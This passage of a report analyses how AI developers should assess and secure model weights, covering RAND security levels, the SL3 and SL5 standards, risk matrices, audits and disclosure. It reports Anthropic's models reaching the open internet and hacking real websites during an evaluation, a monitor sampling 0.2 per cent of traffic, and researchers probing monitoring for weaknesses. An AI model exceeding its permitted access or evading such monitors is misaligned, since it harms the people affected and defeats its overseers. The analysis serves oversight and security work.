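The developer could pay for a better forecast instead of acting on a poor one. The value of information is the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss. A developer who knew for certain which route the attacker would use would fully harden that route and expect to lose 5 units. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure of A expects to lose 9.5, so certainty is worth 4.5 units to them. An analyst with no idea which route the attacker will use would defend both and expect to lose 15, so certainty is worth 10, which is the most that any forecast of the route could be worth.

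Most research leaves some uncertainty. Suppose an intelligence report has a two-thirds chance of raising the analyst's confidence in A from 90 to 95 per cent and a one-third chance of lowering it to 80. Both figures are above the 78 per cent threshold for hardening A, so the analyst would harden it either way. The report makes the forecast more accurate but has no value for this decision. Brown and Cox make the general point that information has no value if it can't change a decision.

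A different investigation has a five in six chance of raising the analyst's confidence to 96 per cent and a one in six chance of lowering it to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, hardening A has an expected loss of 23 units, so hardening both routes instead would save 8. The investigation is worth 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3 units.

These values assume that the attacker sticks to the plan. If the attacker will see the hardening and respond, even a perfect account of their present plan is worthless, because hardening A only sends them to B. Information about the developer's own defences keeps its value. Suppose the developer has partly hardened both routes but doesn't know how well this works. Attackers might get through 7 per cent of the time or 23 per cent, and it considers the two equally likely. It can still harden both fully for another 7 units, and it assumes that an attack will come:

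Without a test: harden fully, 7 + 5 = 12

With a test: (0.5 × 7) + (0.5 × 12) = 9.5

The developer leaves the routes alone if the test shows 7 per cent and pays for full hardening if it shows 23 per cent. The test is therefore worth up to 2.5 units. A red team rarely gives such a definite answer, so a real test would be worth less. The comparison still suggests that a developer facing an observant attacker should pay for tests of its defences before paying for forecasts of the attacker's plans.

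The obvious weakness of value of information as a method is that the developer must estimate what the research will find before doing it. The method can also become an excuse for delay. If a test takes six months and both routes stay open in the meantime, the developer should weigh the risk over those months against the benefit of the test.

### Protecting to a stated attacker class

The developer could also limit a chosen attacker's chance of success on every route. Suppose it decides that an OC3 operation must have no more than a 20 per cent chance on any route. Hardening only A fails this requirement, because the attacker still has a 50 per cent chance on B. Partly hardening both routes meets it, as does fully hardening both, so the developer buys the cheaper option. This method doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, and an OC3 attacker who studies the defences won't find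 a route that exceeds the limit.

A red team can test such a requirement, and customers or regulators can hold several developers to the same one. But a 19 per cent attack success rate satisfies it as fully as a 1 per cent rate. It also does not cover stronger attackers, and an OC4 operation might succeed half the time on the same partly hardened routes.

The choice of class also implies a judgement about probability. A developer that protects against OC3 but not OC5 has decided that an OC5 operation is too unlikely, or too expensive to stop, to be worth defending against. Break-even analysis can make that judgement explicit. If protection against OC5 would cost an extra 30 units and avoid 300 units of expected loss if an attack occurs, a developer that forgoes it is assuming that the chance of such an attack is below 10 per cent.

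### From feasibility scores to security levels

RAND's security levels apply this method to 38 attack vectors. A measure against a vector is added at the lowest level whose matching attackers have a feasibility score above 1 (more than about 20 per cent). Each level also includes all measures from the levels below it. The last column of the table gives a measure from that level's list that is relevant to the attack.

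| Attack vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Measures enter at | Example of a measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | SL1 | Basic security training for new staff |
| Individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | SL2 | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | SL3 | An insider threat programme |
| Side channels | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | SL4 | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaked signals |
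| Military takeover | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | SL5 | Heavier guarding than at SL4 |

The rule makes the lists easier to question, because a critic who disputes a score can see which measures would move. But it depends only on whether a score is above 1, so a 2 has the same effect as a 5, and the cost of the measure makes no difference.

### Why judgement decides the number of layers

Assessing each vector separately ignores how they combine. If a system has eight independent vectors and an attacker has a 15 per cent chance of success on each, every vector would score 1, but an attacker who can try all eight would have a 73 per cent chance of getting in (1 − 0.85⁸).

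The scores also don't cover what happens when a control fails, so RAND added defence in depth, meaning several layers of security that back each other up. It drew up the lists by repeatedly consulting experts, who considered how measures interact as well as what each one does on its own. RAND says it adapted the lists in response to their comments and did not follow a strict formula.

A formula would need to include how often the layers fail together, which nobody has measured. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, and a 5 per cent chance of controlling something all the layers depend on, such as the login system.

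| Layers | Attacker gets through if layers fail independently | With a 5% chance that all fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (as at SL3) | 9% | 13.6% |
| 4 (as at SL4) | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 8 (as at SL5) | 0.007% | 5.0% |

In the last column, going from four layers to eight hardly helps, and the developer would do better to remove the shared dependence. RAND requires four layers at SL4 because states have many zero-days and capabilities years ahead of public knowledge. That is a good reason for several layers, but it doesn't show that four is the right number.

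Brown and Cox also want defenders to spend less effort guessing where an attack will come and more on resilience, the ability to keep working or recover afterwards. That advice suits power grids better than model weights, because engineers can restore a grid but a developer can't recover a stolen copy. For weights, resilience mostly means that when one layer of defence fails, another holds long enough for someone to notice.

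### The SL3 control set

RAND presented its 2024 lists as a starting point rather than a complete standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, turns one of them into 262 controls. RAND adapted these from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US standards agency NIST maintains and many organisations already use. The controls protect against organised cybercrime and insiders, and address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer can introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

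The figure of 31 is slightly higher than the 2024 scores imply. RAND counted eight of the original 38 vectors that year as likely infeasible for OC3 and weaker attackers. That leaves at most 30, so RAND seems to have changed the list, the scores or the cut-off.

Given the timetable, SL3 is a realistic goal for a developer that starts now. It is similar to partly hardening both routes in the two-route example. It costs a moderate amount and leaves no obvious opening, but a much stronger attacker could still exceed the success rates in that example.

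### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND advised developers to put mature versions of one security level's controls in place before paying for the next level's. The exception is measures that take years to build, which a developer that may need a high level soon should start while still working on the lower levels.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues follow that logic in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Their preliminary draft from March covers facilities, hardware and workforce because a developer can't add these at short notice. They assume an attacker matching OC5. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together AI developers, data-centre companies and security specialists. The Task Force's later web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in ten families. This is far fewer than RAND's 262 for SL3 only because the draft leaves out everything that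 can wait.

Here are its main requirements:

- **Network:** Training and internal use of the model take place on a network with no outside connections. Systems that touch the weights sit in a further isolated area, the weight enclave, where hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.
- **Facilities:** Buildings follow US rules for rooms that handle secret intelligence, with shielding against leaked radio signals. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden in the protected areas.
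- **Hardware:** AI chips keep the weights encrypted except inside the chip, and run only approved code. Developers have to ask chip makers for these features years ahead.
- **Workforce:** Staff fall into five tiers with increasingly strict vetting. Only the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They say current commercial chips fall short, and chipmakers' own security assumptions exclude physical attacks. They don't know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an adversary has poisoned. Their draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider but doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned models.

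The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as an option: American developers should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. This is a fifth way to handle an unknown probability, and the two-route example shows when it pays. Suppose a theft costs 1,000 units, the developer has partly hardened both routes, and the chance of an attack is 30 per cent. It has three choices:

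- **Harden both fully now:** 7 + (0.3 × 50) = 22
- **Never harden them fully:** 0.3 × 150 = 45
- **Pay 1 unit to prepare, and harden them fully if a warning comes:** 1 + 0.3 × (7 + 50) = 18.1

Preparing is the cheapest choice if the warning always comes in time, but the worst, with a total of 46, if it never does. It is better than hardening now only if the developer would get a timely warning before at least 86 per cent of attacks.

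A developer is unlikely to get six months' warning that an intelligence service will target it, but it can monitor its own model's capabilities. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most when a developer approaches fully automated AI research, which it should be able to see coming. The timing is tight, because they hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force thinks SL5 will probably arrive too late on the present path.

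### Cost and slower research

Stricter security controls cost money and also slow down the people who build the models. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They were just as divided over limits on outgoing data, which some called an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work and others thought both ineffective and very harmful to that work.

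Several requirements in the SL5 draft would cause delays. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code must first pass testing and be digitally signed. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and staff must carry any transfer above the data limit on encrypted drives, so training one model across several sites may become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which sites physically deliver training updates to each other once a day.

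Good design can reduce these burdens. Under the draft, AI models can run research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Developers can also process a model's answers inside the enclave and send out only the parts they need. RAND similarly argues that safer interfaces would let many people use the weights without being able to copy them, which would make the argument over numbers much less contentious.

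The break-even calculation should include delay. If slower research costs the developer as much as the hardening itself, partly hardening both routes costs 14 units instead of 7, and the attack probability at which it breaks even rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Going on to full hardening would cost 14 to avoid a loss of 10, which is never worthwhile when a theft costs 100. A developer that ignores delay will buy too much security by its own standards, while exaggerating delay will lead it to buy too little, and outsiders will struggle to check the figure. Moving one research team behind the new controls for a month and measuring its output would give better evidence than a guess.

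Where experts disagree about which measures matter most, a developer can begin with the ones that nearly all of them support. RAND found overwhelming agreement on sound basic infrastructure and on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. *AI Security Priorities* also ranks confidential computing fourth for importance. It ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first for importance but an open hub of security resources first for cost-effectiveness, so the most important measure may not be the best use of additional money.

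### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these assessment methods can determine how much risk a developer should accept. RAND says its security levels don't imply what security outcome is required. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe the protection needed against a given attacker and leave each organisation to decide which of its own methods deserve that protection.

If the decision is left to the developer and other people bear most of the harm, the developer will probably spend less than the public would want. Suppose a theft costs the developer 100 units and society as a whole 1,000. In the spending table above, the developer would stop at 14 units, while the public would want it to spend 44. Both amounts are correct given each party's own losses. Unless the developer also cares about the public's losses, someone has to require the extra 30 units of spending or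 pay for it.

*AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. The paper discloses that some of its contributors have an interest in the outcome, as three work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, facilities and personnel security needed for that level. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, as a guide for AI.

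Official standards are at an early stage. According to NIST, the US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes talks on RAND's SL3 standard, the SL5 draft, and a data-centre framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

The SL5 draft lets the developer decide which models need SL5 protection, and the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the rules. That arrangement suits a company protecting its own property. When a model's theft would endanger outsiders, a public authority has a much better claim to choose which class of attacker the defences must stop. The developer, which knows its own systems, can then choose the cheapest defences that would do so.

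## Judging whether an assessment is sound

A board member, auditor or regulator who has to accept or reject a finished assessment often had no part in making it. They may have one afternoon to read a long document with a security level or a percentage on its first page. They can't repeat the work in that time, but they can find out what the conclusion depends on.

### Six questions to ask in order

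| Question | An answer the reader can use | An answer to send back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which attacker? | Ten professionals with six months, $1 million and one corrupt employee | "Sophisticated threat actors" |
| Which assets? | Every copy of the weights on a stated date, including backups and customers' copies | "Our production environment" |
| Which scenarios did the assessors leave out? | A list of excluded attacks, with a reason for each | "The assessment is comprehensive" |
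| Where did each number come from? | A log, a test, or each expert's separate estimate and the basis for it | "Expert judgement" |
| What did anyone test? | The scenario, date, starting access and result of each test | "We carry out regular red teaming" |
| What would change the verdict? | Named events that reopen the assessment, such as a new data centre or a more capable hacking model | "We review it every year" |

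Later answers depend on earlier ones. A reader can't interpret a failed break-in without knowing which attacker the testers were imitating, or a 2 per cent chance of theft without knowing which copies of the weights it covers. If the assessors can't say which attacker they assumed, the reader should send the assessment back before reviewing its numbers.

An assessment also needs to define the attacker, because a security level can keep its name while its scope shrinks. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for models above a certain level of danger. According to Anthropic (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the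 weights or could request temporary access, so the exclusion depended more on access than on skill. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access. A board member who assumed ASL-3 and SL3 were equivalent would overestimate the company's protection against its own staff.

For the second question, a board member can start with seven measures that RAND recommended in 2024. The measures were not yet widespread, but developers could put them in place within a year. They included moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. More than two years later, a developer should be able to explain why any of the seven is unfinished.

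Readers can check an assessment for missing scenarios by thinking of some themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's argument that lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and gives reasons why each is unlikely. Preparing for eight known dangers shows little about how a developer would handle a ninth, so a fairer test uses dangers it hasn't prepared for. An auditor could write down three attacks before reading the assessment, then check whether the assessors had considered them. Finding all three would be only modest evidence that the assessment is complete, because a list covering 60 per cent of the attacks an outsider might think of would include all three about one time in five (0.6³).

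Claims about detection need the same scrutiny, because monitoring that has found no intruder may have missed one. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a later review found this. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the company's monitors sampled only 0.2 per cent of a certain kind of internal traffic. If an attack takes 100 requests and the monitor samples each independently, it has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), and it must then recognise what it has seen. The reader should ask for the sampling rate and for the result of a test of attempts to evade the monitor.

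### Warning signs

A single overall probability without a list of scenarios is the easiest warning sign to spot. If an assessment gives a 3 per cent chance of theft this year, the reader should ask which three attacks contribute most to that figure, and what it would be if a new customer received a copy of the weights. If nobody can recalculate the figure, the reader should treat it as one person's opinion.

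Another warning sign is a developer claiming a security level because it has completed a list of controls. RAND warned against treating its 2024 lists as part of a compliance regime. The newer SL3 control set makes this mistake more tempting, because a developer can count its progress through 262 items. A developer that has implemented 255 of them has completed 97 per cent of the list, but it is still far from SL3 if one of the missing seven is the rule that stops a single employee copying the weights. Evidence for a level has to include attempts to steal the weights by people with the skill and access of the attacker that level is meant to stop, although a few failed attempts prove little.

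Large counts of completed work can mislead in a similar way. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic recently reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is a good sign of effort, but to judge whether the weights are safer, a reader needs to know how many of those issues lay on a route to the weights and how quickly new ones appear.

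Outdated feasibility scores are harder to notice, because a table of numbers looks the same whatever its age. Each score should be accompanied by its date and the AI tools the experts assumed the attacker would have. Readers should question any score for a digital attack that is older than AISI's hardened-range results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic remedy, in which every audit finding states its assumptions and lapses automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, a finding that a theft would take 23 days might assume one data centre and a fixed limit on outgoing traffic, and would lapse when the developer opened a second site.

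### Colour-coded risk matrices

Many assessments summarise their results in a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Assessors put each risk in a square, and the square's colour sets the risk's priority. In 2008 Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can rank risks less accurately than chance would.

In an invented example, a developer calls an annual probability high if it is above 50 per cent and a loss high if it is above $5 billion. A risk is red if both are high, amber if only one is, and green if neither is.

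| Risk | Chance this year | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak of a training method | 65% | $1 billion | Amber | $650 million |
| Theft of an older model | 35% | $4 billion | Green | **$1.4 billion** |
| Theft of the newest model | 5% | $7 billion | Amber | $350 million |

The risk to the older model has the largest expected loss, more than twice that of the next risk, but it is rated green, so a developer that follows the colours will deal with it last. Neither of its figures crosses a threshold, but two middling figures multiplied together can exceed a high one multiplied by a low one. The matrix ranks the older model wrongly against both of the other risks, while a coin toss for each comparison would be right half the time on average.

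This happens when severe risks tend to be rare and frequent risks tend to be mild. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, calls this pattern a negative correlation between probability and impact. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox thought the pattern might be common in practice. But he also said matrices can be very useful when the severe risks are the likely ones. Weight security probably fits the negative pattern, at least in part, because bulk phishing is constant and usually does little damage, while an OC5 operation is rare and could steal everything.

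Cox also objected that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten, and that it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. In the example above, a loss of $6 billion and a loss of $600 billion would go in the same row. A matrix for weight theft also requires a probability of attack for each risk, which scenario-based assessors decline to estimate, and includes it in a form that nobody can check.

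Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined Cox's criticism using a public health case about tainted blood, and they say that a matrix can still help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. That is a reasonable use in a meeting, but before approving a budget, the reader should ask for the ranges behind each square. The assessor can use those ranges to rank the risks directly, and will have chosen the colours by intuition if there are none.

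### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify this, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment (Reuters, carried by Daily Sabah). The Financial Times also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

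These accounts identify the asset as the weights and also identify the attacker, because SL3 refers to a known class of attacker. If the rating is right, the two companies can probably stop most crime syndicates and insiders, or come close to it, but shouldn't expect to stop a capable intelligence service. The accounts leave out who made the assessments and when, which systems the assessors examined, what they tested, and whether they used RAND's 2024 list or the longer one from August 2026. The two people and Rosen may also have relied on the same assessments, in which case their accounts are not independent.

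A rating of "at or just below" SL3 covers a wide range of situations. One developer might miss SL3 because it is slow to install updates on staff phones, and another because a single researcher can copy the weights. Both would be "just below", but the second problem is far more serious. A reader can't tell from the published rating which of these situations a company is closer to, or whether the two companies have the same weaknesses.

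The finding about states was the least surprising part, although headlines concentrated on China. Anthropic had said in August that its protections were not sufficient against nation-state hackers using advanced methods, and that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached that standard. It would be more worrying if either company fell short of SL3 itself, because ordinary criminals and employees might then succeed too. The rating is not evidence in either case that anyone has stolen weights, has tried to, or plans to.

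The companies' replies don't settle whether the assessment is sound. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for more investment and for co-operation with government, while OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In that account, neither company disputed the level or offered a different one.

The rating may also be out of date. According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, which any earlier assessment would have missed. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model from November to January, partly to improve protection of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports him saying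 he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The quoted condition doesn't specify what result would satisfy him, so a board member should ask.

### What developers publish about weight security

Developers describe their security by the attackers it is meant to stop or by a security level, and the main frameworks don't give a probability of theft. Omitting one is defensible because nobody could check such a figure for theft by a state. But readers need to distinguish between the defences a developer has now, those it plans to build, and those it recommends to others.

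Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes present defences. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the appendix on weights, the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, while sophisticated insiders and states that can chain together new zero-days are out of scope. This clearly answers the question about the attacker, and few companies volunteer such an unflattering answer.

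Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns of one table. SL4 appears only in the industry column, so a reader who searched the policy for "SL4" could easily mistake a recommendation for a promise. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once a model could replace the scarce experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at the weapons threshold. At the automated research threshold, it promises ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

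Other developers have used different scales. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND security levels that rose with a model's capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 linked security controls to its own High and Critical capability grades. To compare the three companies, a regulator would have to ask each one the same question, such as whether an OC3 group helped by a corrupt researcher could copy the newest weights.

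Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also has caveats about six of them, which Anthropic has redacted without identifying the six. Suppose a reader wants to rely on the data limit and the two-person rule. If any six of the ten are equally likely to have caveats, the chance that both of these are free of them is:

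(4 ÷ 10) × (3 ÷ 9) = 13 per cent

A caveat may be trivial, but the reader should assume that at least one of the two controls has an exception.

An outside reviewer could examine the redacted material, but Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's procedures, but the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risk assessment itself is adequate.

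### What outsiders can demand

In Europe, a regulator can already ask for some of the answers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to model serious risks using scenarios and to set a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for states, and any other attackers the company expects, so a company that expects intelligence services to target it must include them. The code doesn't tie the goal to a RAND level, so the regulator still has to judge whether the defences would meet it.

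Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Auditors will first have to settle what a pass means. A developer with a weak policy can easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that policy. To check whether a specified attacker could get the weights, an auditor needs people able to test the developer's systems and access to those systems.

Members of Congress can also question companies by letter, as Representative Ro Khanna did in September 2026. Unlike a subpoena, a letter doesn't compel an answer, but an evasive reply to a precise question is informative. "Could one employee copy your newest model?" would be harder to evade than "Do you take security seriously?"

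For a permanent arrangement, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American regimes that enforce security standards in high-risk industries. They found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance and a way of enforcing it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained. They then outlined four options for AI:

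| Option | Developers covered | How anyone would check | Security achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards that the government enforces | All that build high-risk models | Audits, inspections and the government's own penetration tests | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want to sell to the federal government | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | Those that volunteer | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | Medium-low |
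| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to take part | No formal regime | Low |

In the last column, Mitch and colleagues judge regimes that don't yet exist. Their reasoning is plausible, because a voluntary scheme that demands protection against attacks by states may lose its members. The cost to industry follows the opposite pattern and is highest for the first option. By the four tests, weight security now has fairly detailed requirements, thanks to RAND, but little checking and almost no enforcement.

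Outside auditors could check a developer's assessment. Brundage and colleagues want them to verify developers' claims using confidential information, and include theft of a model among the risks to examine. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. So for now, even a good audit of weight security will depend partly on the company's honesty.

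The developer usually pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a legal requirement for audits. Their proposal therefore deserves close examination, though this interest doesn't make it wrong.

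In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legislation with stronger powers than most of these. It would require independent testing, place evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, and let regulators block training as well as release if they judged the risk unacceptable. The evaluators could ask the six questions before a new set of weights existed, which is better than asking afterwards.

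### How much to disclose

A published assessment can help a thief. In the two-route example, an attacker who learns which route is hardened takes the other. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of AI training data. That precaution is sensible when the developer's own models may be among the attackers.

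Secrecy can protect a developer from embarrassment as well as from attackers, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind it. One way to decide what to publish is to ask, for each piece of information, whether it would save an attacker work and whether it would change a reader's verdict. By this test, a company can easily justify disclosing that it doesn't claim to stop states, because an intelligence service planning an operation will find that out for itself, while customers and legislators have no other way to know. The name of the one account that can bypass the two-person rule could save a thief weeks, and the public doesn't need it. The public does need to know that such an account exists and that somebody independent has judged the risk.

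Boards and regulators should see more than the public does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, and in some cases the regulator, gets the full report. Some auditors might read the most sensitive parts only on the company's premises. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists, to give the full report to at least 200 employees, and to let any external reviewer comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Each extra reader is another person a spy could bribe, so the most sensitive details should go only to a few people who can act on them.

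Many details also become safer to publish with time. In early 2026, a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. A developer can describe such a flaw once a second test has confirmed the fix. It can immediately publish how many flaws remain open and how old the oldest is.
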